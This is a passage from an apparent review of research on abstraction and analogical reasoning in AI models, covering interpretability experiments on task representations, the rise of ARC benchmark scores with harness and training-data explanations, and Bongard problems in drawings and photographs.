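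Tasks with the same action may also look alike, so Mondorf and colleagues repeated the analysis, comparing only tasks with the same kind of layout and similar grid sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells. Under the strictest matching, Qwen3.5-27B's peak score for action fell only to 71.6%. The score from visual features alone, without the model, was 59.96%. The grouping therefore reflects more than the measured visual features, although the researchers may have missed some.

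The score for selectors measures overall similarity, so a distinction carried by a small part of the representation would hardly affect it. The model could therefore represent "inside", a concept used mainly to select objects, even though that score is low. VARC's representations do contain such a distinction. Within a cluster of tasks that expand the edges of objects, the tasks about objects inside a region are separate from those about objects outside one.

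Mondorf and colleagues call their evidence correlational because they did not test whether the models use these representations to solve the tasks. Grouping tasks by action is also evidently not enough to solve them. Qwen3.5-9B grouped tasks about as well as Gemma-4-31B did (peaks of 69.7% and 68.4%), but solved only 33% of the test inputs, compared with 58% for Gemma-4-31B.

The researchers suggest shifting a task's representation towards a particular cluster to see whether the model then applies that cluster's action. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar experiment on networks that had to infer which task they faced. Replacing the part of the representation that encoded the task with a chosen mixture of tasks moved the outputs towards those predicted for the mixture. In one experiment, a measure of the mismatch between outputs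 and predictions fell from 0.23 to 0.06, where 0 is a perfect match. Nobody has yet reported such a test on ConceptARC-100.

### Changing the answer from inside

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) did intervene, but on a much simpler task. They gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern made from random words, followed by an unfinished third example. In an ABA pattern the third word repeats the first, and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second. The model completed 95% of the patterns correctly.

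The researchers wanted to know whether the model represents a word's role in the pattern (A or B) separately from the word itself. They used pairs of prompts like these, shortened here to one example each:

| Prompt | Pattern | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| cup dog cup, sky pen … | ABA | sky |
| dog cup cup, pen sky … | ABB | sky |
| The top prompt, with the representation of its second "cup" copied from the end of "dog cup cup" | ABA in the text, ABB in the copied part | pen, if the representation carries the role |

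Both prompts have "cup" as the third word and "sky" as the correct answer, but "cup" plays role A in one and role B in the other. If the copying makes "pen" more likely, the researchers must have carried over something about the pattern, rather than the word "cup" or the other prompt's answer.

The copying shifted the model's preference as predicted, and it worked through a fairly small number of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Yang and colleagues describe three stages. Heads in early layers mark words by their role, heads in middle layers predict which role comes next, and heads in later layers fetch the word that has that role in the unfinished example. When the researchers switched off the most influential heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. They had to switch off nearly all of the least influential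 heads in the same layers to get the same effect.

This is strong evidence that the model solves these patterns using roles that apply to any word. The roles are not perfectly abstract, because the representations also contain some information about the particular words. The task is narrow, since a solver only has to notice which word repeats.

### Same score, different mechanism

If a model can complete patterns of random words, it has apparently learned the rule, so what does the internal evidence add? Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, give a good answer. They trained small networks from scratch on the same two patterns, using different training sets. In some sets, any word could play either role. In others, half the words appeared only as A and the other half only as B, so a network could learn each word's usual role instead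 of the pattern.

All the networks scored close to 100% on new problems of the kind they had trained on. Li and Webb then altered the representation of the third word to swap its role, and measured how often the network's answer flipped to the one the other pattern would give. It flipped 98% of the time in networks trained with unrestricted words and close to 0% of the time in those trained with fully restricted words, a difference that the accuracy scores did not show.

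A better behavioural test can sometimes reveal such a difference too. Li and Webb tested the networks on problems that reversed the words' usual roles. Networks trained on fully restricted words from a vocabulary of only 100 failed, while those with larger vocabularies passed, however restricted the words had been in training. The reversed problems work like the target ijkl, which distinguishes a rule that changes the last letter from one that changes the third. But the researchers knew which problems to set because they had built the shortcut into the training data.

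Other networks were designed to have the same accuracy. For *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), researchers worked out six different procedures for one task and built 100 networks to carry out each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate.

Networks can also share one part of a mechanism and differ in another. Li and Webb's networks had early heads like those in Llama3-70B but applied the rule differently, without the middle and late heads that Yang and colleagues found. Even networks with no attention heads had a flip rate of 100% when trained on varied data.

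### Finding a relation and applying it

Interventions can also help locate the cause of a failure. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on word analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell. The study kept only analogies for which the model knew both facts and could not guess the answer when the second term (here, "Jane Austen") was removed. This made it unlikely that a model failed because it didn't know the facts or succeeded through simple association.

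The researchers replaced the first pair in each failed analogy with a pair from a solved analogy that used the same relation. This corrected 32% to 38% of the errors, depending on the model. In those cases, the model had probably failed to extract the relation from the original pair. For the errors that remained, they copied the representation of the second item ("Jane Austen" in the example) to the position of the word "as", which corrected another 26% to 38%. Here the model seems to have had the information it needed but failed to pass it on to the second half of the analogy. Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who mostly struggle to find the relation but can apply it fairly easily once they have it.

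The second set of figures is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and reported the one that worked best. Both experiments covered only three relations. Even so, the results suggest that the models fail at analogies for at least two reasons, which a count of wrong answers would not distinguish.

Lee and colleagues' evidence about stories is weaker. They trained a simple classifier on Qwen2.5-14B's representations to tell whether two stories were analogous or merely shared similar nouns. Its accuracy averaged 82.9% across layers 20 to 30. But the analogous stories had few nouns in common and the others had many, so the classifier could have succeeded by detecting shared words. A fairer test would include analogous stories with many shared nouns and unrelated stories with few.

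In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied analogy as a mapping between two whole domains. They invented two sets of items with the same pattern of relations within each, taught a tiny network most of the matches between the sets, and tested it on the rest. As the network learned to supply the missing matches, its representations of the two sets took on the same geometric arrangement, so it could get from an item to its counterpart by adding roughly the same list of numbers each time. The researchers found a similar alignment in the later layers of two Gemma 2 models. This alignment closely resembles Gentner's idea of matching two structures, but the researchers acknowledge that much of their evidence is correlational.

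### A concept can be present but unused

*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* looked for representations of a concept that stay the same when the form of the question changes. The researchers gave examples of opposites in English, in French and as multiple-choice questions to Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion weights. They found a few attention heads whose output depended mainly on the concept, and added these outputs together to form a "concept vector". This vector sometimes represented the correct concept even when the model answered incorrectly.

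The researchers found no such representation for "previous" and "next". On a scale where 1 means a head's outputs were grouped perfectly by concept, the best head scored 0.75 for concepts such as "antonym", but no head scored above 0.16 for "previous" and "next". Yet the larger model was 98% accurate at giving the previous or next item in familiar lists, such as the days of the week. It seems to have handled different kinds of problem about "next" separately. The researchers looked only for linear representations, a relatively simple kind, so they may have missed a more complex one.

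To test whether the models use concept vectors, the researchers wrote prompts that mixed pairs of opposites with pairs of English and French words. Adding the vector for "antonym" made the model more likely to answer with an opposite. But when the prompt contained no examples, adding this vector produced the right answer only 14% of the time in the smaller model and 2% in the larger one. Adding a "function vector", built from the heads with the greatest effect on the answer, produced the right answer 50% and 58% of the time.

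The same researchers extended the work to four models and seven concepts. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) describes a mixed prompt that ends with the word "salty". Before the researchers added any vector, Llama 3.1 70B gave "sweet" a probability of only 2% and favoured the French translation of "salty". The table shows which output gained most when they added each vector for "antonym".

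| Examples used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| French | The start of a French opposite, up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The function vector carried the form of the examples as well as the concept, while the concept vector pushed the model towards the same word each time. The two vectors came from different parts of the network. In all four models, none of the five heads that best represented the concepts was among the five that most affected the answers.

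Opiełka and colleagues conclude that language models do form abstract representations of relations, but mostly answer by mechanisms tied to the form of the question. To explain this, they suggest that the concept heads may identify the task while other heads carry it out, or may belong to a backup system that usually has little effect.

This complicates the findings about ABA and ABB patterns. Yang and colleagues report that their middle-layer heads are essentially the same heads that produce function vectors (the two measures correlate at 0.82). The study used a single prompt format, so those heads may represent roles in a way that works for any word but not for every question format. Repeating the experiment with multiple-choice patterns would test this.

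### What outsiders cannot inspect, and what inspection can miss

Outsiders cannot run any of these experiments on a closed model, because its developer does not publish the weights. The studies above therefore used small networks or open models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and most of the open models were at least a generation old by late 2026. Developers can inspect their own closed models, as Anthropic did when it traced how Claude adds two numbers, but other researchers cannot repeat the work.

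Results from one open model may not carry over to closed models, or even to other open ones. Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, disturbed the inner workings of several models as they wrote analogies, and found that the regions that most influenced the variety of the analogies differed substantially between models.

Reasoning models pose a further difficulty. Mondorf and colleagues recorded representations just after the model had read the demonstrations, before it wrote out its reasoning. The model may generate or reject many candidate rules in the thousands of words that follow, and a single early recording would miss them.

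The researcher also has to choose which labels to look for. If Mondorf and colleagues had tested only the benchmark's 16 concepts, they would have found a modest score of 64.5% and missed the stronger grouping by action. Some other grouping that nobody has thought to test may describe the model even better.

Causal evidence has this weakness too. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) notes that different changes to a model's representations can have the same effect on its behaviour. So a successful intervention shows that the altered numbers can influence the answer, but not that the researcher has correctly identified what they represent.

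### What this adds to the letter-string dispute

Taylor Webb, whose 2023 study began the dispute over letter strings, also worked on both studies of ABA and ABB patterns. Yang and colleagues argue that their results are strikingly at odds with the view of language models as "approximate retrieval" engines. Their argument is good for these patterns, because a model cannot look up the answer to a pattern of random words, and the interventions show that it tracks the words' roles. This is evidence against any general claim that language models only match familiar text.

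But letter-string problems usually depend on "successor" rather than repetition, and the evidence is against an abstract mechanism for that concept. Moving 10 or 20 letters in Lewis and Mitchell's problems cut Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 35% to zero. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* found that the model's representations of "next" in these problems did not match those for familiar lists. This fits Lewis and Mitchell's view that models rely on familiar sequences instead of a general idea of succession. A model can evidently have an abstract mechanism for one relation but not another, so whether language models reason by analogy may depend on the relation.

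These results don't refute the argument that counting is the real obstacle, since a model might recognise the relation but be unable to apply it in a strange alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* gives a small example of a model having trouble with one step of a problem in the ordinary alphabet. After two examples of replacing the first letter with its predecessor, a Gemma model got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time, although it always copied the last letter correctly. That accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model missed the rule or couldn't work backwards through the alphabet.

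An experiment like Lee and colleagues' could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could copy a model's representation of the rule from a successor problem it gets right into a shuffled-alphabet problem it gets wrong. If the answer became correct, the model had probably failed to recognise the relation, as Lewis and Mitchell would expect. If the answer stayed wrong even though the copied representation worked in other problems, the model more likely had trouble moving along the new alphabet, as Webb and his co-authors argue.

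## What do rising scores on the ARC benchmarks show?

Outsiders cannot inspect the strongest closed models, but they can follow the models' scores on the ARC benchmarks, which have risen fast. Higher scores could mean that systems have become better at abstraction. They could also mean that systems try more candidate rules, have trained on more puzzles like those in the test, or remember more from one step to the next. Published experiments isolate the effect of memory quite well, but they are much worse at separating the other three explanations.

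### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet published ARC in 2019 together with a definition of intelligence based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how skilled it already is at a particular task (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). For example, a person who plays Go fairly well after fifty games has learned more efficiently than a program that beats every human after millions of practice games.

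On this definition, two systems with the same score can differ greatly in intelligence. Suppose a person solves a puzzle after seeing three demonstrations, and a program solves it after training on a million similar puzzles. Their scores are equal, but the person needed far less experience.

Chollet wanted ARC to be a test that nobody could practise for. Each task has its own rule, so a system cannot have memorised it, and includes only a handful of demonstrations, which is too few for ordinary statistical learning.

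### Scores from 2020 to 2026

| Date | System | Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% |
| 2024 | Contest entry | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 76% and 88% |
| 2025 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% |
| December 2026 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% |

The 2020 winner searched through hand-written operations, and this remained the usual approach for about three years. The 2024 entry used test-time training, in which a network trains further on the demonstrations for the tasks it has to solve.

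Ordinary language models made little progress on ARC between 2020 and 2024. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), said that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. The preview of o3, a reasoning model, then scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities".

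The winning score fell in 2025 because the test was harder. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, but its rules involve more steps, and people take about 300 seconds per task instead of 30. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, gives the winning score as 24%, at a computing cost of 20 cents per task. A year later, four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. Chen's system ran offline on hidden tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026), so it could not use a large commercial model.

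### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the single puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. A player might press a key, see a block move, and then have to work out what the block can pass through and what ends the level. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from earlier ones.

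The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people who are also new to the game. The comparison for each level rests on a ratio:

relative efficiency = actions in the human baseline ÷ actions the system took

If the baseline is 30 actions and a system takes 60, its relative efficiency is one half. The official score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, combines these comparisons across all levels and games. A system gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline.

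This score is not the percentage of games a system solves. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public ones. A typical person evidently fails some levels or takes more actions than the baseline.

The foundation counts actions to penalise systems that try things blindly. It also treats the count as a stand-in for things such as time, computing and risk. But a system can reason for as long as it likes between actions without affecting its score. The score also leaves out whatever the system learned before the test, which is a large part of what Chollet's definition is about. A system that had practised on thousands of similar games could score as high as one that had never seen a game.

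The designers tried to make such practice less useful by requiring each game to be new. They checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, in which case the games were probably too similar. They also had programs play at random for a million steps, and required that these never beat any level after the first.

### One model, two scores

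When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the leading models scored below 1%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had already solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

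The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

OpenAI changed two settings. "Retained reasoning" kept the model's private reasoning available from one move to the next. "Compaction" replaced the older part of a long record with a summary instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so the contribution of each setting is unclear.

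Some accounts overstate the harness's effect. The 7.8% score comes from games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished and the 38.3% from a different set, but Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026), a company blog post, compares the two and concludes that the harness raised the score fivefold.

ARC Prize has since tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on the unpublished games with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The provider's adapter preserves the model's own reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

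| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings, but the gap at maximum effort is still 36 percentage points. ARC Prize publishes single runs, so the small differences in the right-hand column may be due to chance.

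Extra effort helped a lot with the standard harness. This may be because a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out much of the game again at each move, and does this better when it thinks longer. Extra effort also made the runs cheaper, because the model needed fewer moves. With the adapter, the scores are too close to 100% to show whether effort matters.

Other models show similar gaps. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 49.8% with the standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter, and that GPT-6.2 Astra, Astra's successor, scores 70.3% and 100%. Ranking models by their standard scores would put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, at 81.2%, even though GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect score with its adapter.

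These results also make it harder to interpret transcripts of failures. Before OpenAI's experiment, the foundation had studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the foundation attributed the low scores to three recurring reasoning errors. OpenAI saw the same kind of confusion in Sol's runs, but much of it went away when the model could remember its own thoughts. Remembering the game was therefore a large auxiliary demand for Sol, and a model that can't remember its earlier thoughts can look like one that reasons badly. This doesn't refute the foundation's analysis, which concerned other models.

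### Which harness is fairer?

In its testing policy, which Melanie Mitchell and two other academics review, ARC Prize says it prefers a standard harness so that every test-taker, human or machine, follows the same procedure and nobody benefits from extra information or strategy. The foundation also wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built software around it. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

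OpenAI replies that its models are trained to keep their reasoning, and that its products run them with both settings switched on. A harness that discards the reasoning tests the model under conditions it was not built for. Every harness involves choices that affect the score, so treating the result as a measure of the model alone would be misleading.

The foundation's objection is strong against harnesses that contain knowledge of particular games, but much weaker against an adapter that only preserves memory. Such an adapter gives the model no hint about the rules or the goal. It arguably also makes the test more like what people experience, since human players don't forget their plans after every move. The adapter score is probably the better measure of whether a model can work out an unfamiliar rule.

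The standard harness also lets testers compare different companies' models when each gets the same help, and it tests whether a model can decide what is worth writing down. Testers can read its notes, but they can't see the reasoning that an adapter preserves. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them, which seems the right solution.

Some harnesses fall between these two kinds because they contain no knowledge of any game but supply a method. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one, called Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026). It has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 38.3% in OpenAI's experiment. The comparison slightly favours Schema, because the team ran Sol a second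 time on games where it had scored below 80 and kept the better result. Still, most of the improvement must come from the harness, since the model's weights were the same.

Sol had to discover the rules of each game itself, so it could evidently do much more than its official score of 7.8% suggested. But people had given it the idea of investigating a game as a physicist would. GPT-6 Astra seems to have needed less of this help. ARC Prize observed it turning game mechanics into logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them.

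Storing a game's history outside the model may also achieve much of what Schema does. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, keeps a log of the whole game, and the model looks up only the parts it needs. Its developers cite research in which this method matched Schema's scores with roughly a fifth of the billed text.

### What would each explanation predict?

The four possible explanations of a rising score lead to different expectations.

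| Explanation | What we should see |
|---|---|
| Better abstraction | The score holds up when puzzles look different or come from a new source |
| More search | The score rises with the number of candidate rules or plans a system tries |
| Training on similar puzzles | The score falls when puzzles look unfamiliar, and systems trained on little except such puzzles do well |
| Better memory between steps | The same model does better on long games when it can keep its reasoning |

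The evidence for memory is the strongest, because OpenAI and ARC Prize changed the harness while keeping the model the same. But memory between steps cannot explain the rise on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, where ARC Prize gives a model the whole task at once and collects a single answer. It also doesn't explain all of the rise on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without an adapter, while the leading models in March scored below 1%, so the models themselves must have improved at something.

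### Search

Some systems explicitly search through candidate solutions. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman describes having a language model write hundreds of programs for a task, ranking them by how well they reproduced the demonstrations, and asking the model to improve the best ones. For ARC-AGI-2, where the programs became unwieldy, Berman switched to instructions in plain English. The Decoder reports that the company Poetiq put GPT-5.2 in a similar loop, in which the model writes code for a task, the system checks it, and several independent runs are combined.

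Search can solve some ARC tasks even without a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program by Case and Danger that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks using about 30 seconds of processor time per task. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with the winning system of 2025, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

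Using 172 times as much computing roughly halved o3's share of failed tasks, from 24.3% to 12.5%. That gain is much smaller than the jump from GPT-4o's 5% of tasks solved to o3's 75.7% at the lower computing setting. More computing of this kind is therefore unlikely to explain the whole jump, although o3 may also have tried and rejected many rules within its reasoning at the lower setting.

Search can depend on abstraction, because a search succeeds only if the right rule is among the candidates. AlexNot, for example, relies on pattern-matchers that its designers based on core knowledge, such as the idea of an object. A better test would compare two systems that are allowed the same number of candidates. If the newer one finds the rule within its first three candidates and the older one needs three hundred, the improvement comes from better candidates rather than more search.

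ARC-AGI-3 penalises blind search in the game, since every experiment uses an action, but it doesn't penalise search inside the system's own model of the game. A system with a program like Schema's could try ten thousand plans in its simulation and then play only the best one.

### Training on similar puzzles

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading reasoning models have trained on many ARC-like puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent new tasks, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this process could produce millions of tasks that cover most of the ideas in the test. The hidden test tasks would still be new to the model, but not very different from those it had practised.

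The foundation's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. While solving a task, the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)". ARC assigns those colours to those digits, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Since the assignment is arbitrary, the model almost certainly learned it from ARC material, but this evidence doesn't show how much that material raised its score.

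OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on ARC's public training tasks. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training when it announced the scores, so it is unknown how much the training helped.

Small networks can score fairly well on ARC by training on puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained one from scratch in an hour and a half on ARC puzzles alone, with no ordinary text. The training data included the demonstrations of the tasks it then had to solve, and it scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Vakde points out that every concept in these test tasks also occurs in the training tasks. The network scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, but Faisal mentions a larger one, with 76 million weights and also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard in 2026.

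However, familiarity alone does not explain large models' success. The foundation reports that language models without long reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, even though their training data had grown enormously since 2019. Models began to do well when they could reason at length about a new task. The foundation takes this as a sign of some genuine fluid intelligence, its term for reasoning about new problems, but thinks this ability still depends on the model already knowing a lot about the field.

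### Changing the symbols

Beger and colleagues tested familiarity more directly when they replaced the colour digits with punctuation marks. GPT-5.2 lost accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 as well as on ARC-AGI-1, as the averages over two runs show:

| Tasks | Digits | Symbols | Share of the score that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 79.0% | 65.2% | 82% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 23.0% | 15.1% | 66% |

GPT-5.2's scores should have stayed the same if it had solved these tasks purely by abstraction and could read both versions equally well, and should have collapsed if it had relied entirely on the familiar digits. The results lie between these two outcomes, nearer to the first. The proportional loss was larger on ARC-AGI-2, but those scores are less stable, with 16.8% and 13.5% in the two runs that used symbols.

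If punctuation is simply harder to read, the test overestimates the effect of training. But the test could also underestimate that effect, because the tasks were public, and a model that had learned a task's rule during training could still apply it after the symbols changed. So the 82% does not measure how much of the score comes from abstraction.

New tasks avoid the problem of remembered rules. Models did much worse on the new tasks in the PotARCin study than on the public ones, though the new ones were probably harder. A cleaner experiment would compare scores on new tasks before and after shuffling their colour digits.

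### How good is the evidence for better abstraction?

The best evidence among these scores is GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The games were unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them. Blind experimenting would have taken many actions, but ARC Prize reports that the model used fewer than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. A rule that worked only on the first few levels would probably have failed later, when the games combine several ideas. By any ordinary standard, the model quickly learned the rules of unfamiliar games and used them.

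One remaining doubt is that developers could have trained their models on large numbers of similar games, as they probably did with grid puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores are weak evidence that at least the public games were familiar. It scored 13.3% on those and 7.8% on the unpublished ones, although ARC Prize considers the public games harder. With so few games, the difference could be chance, and it has no direct bearing on Astra, which got almost everything right on the unpublished set.

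The other doubt is about which concepts the model used. Some of o3's correct grids on ConceptARC came with unintended rules, and a score based on actions cannot reveal such rules any better than a score based on grids. Researchers could classify the rules in Astra's shorthand for game mechanics, as Beger and colleagues classified o3's, and then change the look of a game to see which rules still worked.

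Chen's 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 is harder to interpret than Astra's score but easier to investigate. A system small enough to run offline solved nearly all of a hidden set of tasks on which the best entry scored 24% a year earlier. Whether this reflects better abstraction depends on how many puzzles the system trained on, how similar they were, and how many candidate answers it considers. The winning systems are open source, so researchers can shuffle the colours, limit the number of candidates or retrain with fewer puzzles, and see how much the score drops.

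## Do results from idealised domains carry over to realistic material?

GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize does not regard the score as proof of general intelligence, and notes that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. A similar objection applies to letter strings and matrices, because an artificial domain may leave out whatever makes abstraction hard or useful outside a test.

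Idealised domains may leave out the task of deciding what is relevant. Mitchell points out that when the coronavirus pandemic began, people compared it to a fire, a tsunami and a war. Each comparison draws on different facts, such as how the disease spread, how suddenly it arrived or how governments had to respond. A person could mention thousands of other facts about the pandemic, but only a few about the string abc. A system that does well on strings might therefore do badly in a real situation. Conversely, a system may cope well with everyday material even if it does badly on strange strings.

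Mitchell recommends idealised domains despite this risk, and cites a DeepMind study for the contrary view that general abilities need much richer experience.

### Does generalisation need a rich world?

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, trained a neural network to follow instructions such as "put the picture frame on the bed". Its training covered lifting ten objects but putting only three of them on the bed. The researchers then told it to put the other seven there. They ran the same task in a plain grid and in a simulated 3D room.

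| World | Practised instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, whole area seen from above | 99% | 40% |
| Grid, view centred on the network's position | 93% | 60% |
| 3D room, first-person view | 99% | 63% |

Someone who had run only the first version would have concluded that this kind of network generalises poorly. Hill and colleagues warn that simple stimuli can prevent important abilities from emerging, and suggest that strong generalisation may need a rich environment.

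The middle row weakens that suggestion, because changing the point of view produced most of the improvement even though the world was still a bare grid. The number of objects seems to have mattered too, since the network scored over 90% on a similar task in the 3D room when it practised with more objects. Each figure in the table averages only five training runs, and Hill and colleagues acknowledge that even their 3D room is far simpler than reality.

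Their experiments also changed the world in which the network learned. They give good reason not to judge a type of network by training it only on something like RAVEN. But a language model has already learned from a huge variety of text before it is given a letter-string problem, so the results don't show that such problems are a poor test of its abilities. To find out whether they are, testers need to present the same concepts in both artificial and realistic material.

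### The same concepts in drawings and photographs

In *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk (2024) recreated 60 Bongard problems with photographs and called the set Bongard-RWR, for "real-world representations". In a Bongard problem, the solver states what distinguishes six pictures on the left from six on the right. In one of Bongard's originals, the drawings on the left contain one line and those on the right contain two. In another, a triangle is above a circle on the left and below it on the right. The researchers found most of the photographs through an image search engine, but for seven problems built the scenes by hand and photographed them.

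They tested eight models from 2024 on these problems, on Bongard's hundred drawings, and on two existing sets of photographs about everyday concepts, such as "a person driving a car". Averaging the published scores of the four commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) gives these results:

| Problems | Model sees the whole problem at once | Model describes each picture first |
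|---|---|---|
| Bongard's drawings | 11% | 18% |
| Bongard's concepts in photographs (Bongard-RWR) | 4% | 14% |
| Everyday actions in photographs (Bongard HOI) | 21% | 43% |
| Everyday scenes in photographs (Bongard-OpenWorld) | 21% | 47% |

The models did much better on photographs of everyday concepts than on photographs of Bongard's concepts, so the kind of concept evidently mattered a lot. Małkiński and colleagues conclude that the models were generally weak at abstract visual reasoning, and that the unfamiliar drawings were not the main problem. A tester who had used only the drawings would have correctly predicted that the models would struggle with the same concepts in photographs.

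Bongard-RWR covers only some of the hundred original problems, so the comparison between drawings and photographs is inexact. Photographs also add distractions, such as colour. When the researchers removed the colour, most of the open models they retested became better at sorting new pictures into the right group.

People did far better than the models, with thirty participants solving an average of 39.2 of the 60 photographic problems (65%). The weakest participant solved 23, about as many as all eight models solved between them using every method the researchers tried. Experts marked the people's answers, while the four commercial models voted on the models' answers. A model's answer needed only two of the four votes to count as correct, so harsh marking is unlikely to explain the gap.

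### Was the obstacle seeing or reasoning?

A model that can't detect which way a line points will fail on both drawings and photographs, however well it reasons, so failing on both doesn't show that a model reasons badly.

*Bongard-RWR+* (Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025), a larger follow-up, gives some evidence about this. It contains 5,400 problems built from AI-generated images that look like photographs. For the concept "vertical", the images might show a tree, a building and a standing person. Two people checked every image, and the team discarded 30.2%. The problems are less varied than their number suggests, because the researchers started with 54 of the original 60 problems and made 100 versions of each by pairing ten left sides with ten right sides.

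The best of four open models, InternVL2.5, chose the right concept 91% of the time from two options and 57% from 16. With 16 options, it was right about 75% of the time on concepts of shape, size and branching, but less than half the time on contour, rotation and angle. The last three concepts depend on subtle visual details or exact spatial relationships, which suggests that visual perception was part of the difficulty.

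The models did much worse when they had to decide whether a new image belonged on the left or the right. All four scored between 48% and 50%, and guessing would score 50%. Choosing a concept from a list may be easier because a model can reject options that have nothing to do with the pictures. Working from InternVL2.5's written descriptions of the images, the same four models scored between 51% and 58%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that accepts only text, scored 57%.

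The descriptions may have left out what mattered, so these modest scores do not necessarily show that the models could not reason when another model described the pictures for them. A description of a tree might mention its leaves and colour but not that it stands upright, which makes it useless for the concept "vertical". Nobody can know which details to mention before comparing the two sides. People often solve Bongard problems by making such comparisons directly, but the 2024 models did worse when Małkiński and colleagues had them compare pictures in pairs. The best result on the photographs in these paired comparisons was 2 out of 60.

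Bongard's original problems use simple drawings, but the solver still has to decide what is relevant. The objection that idealised domains are artificial applies more strongly to number versions of Raven's matrices, where someone has already picked out the attributes.

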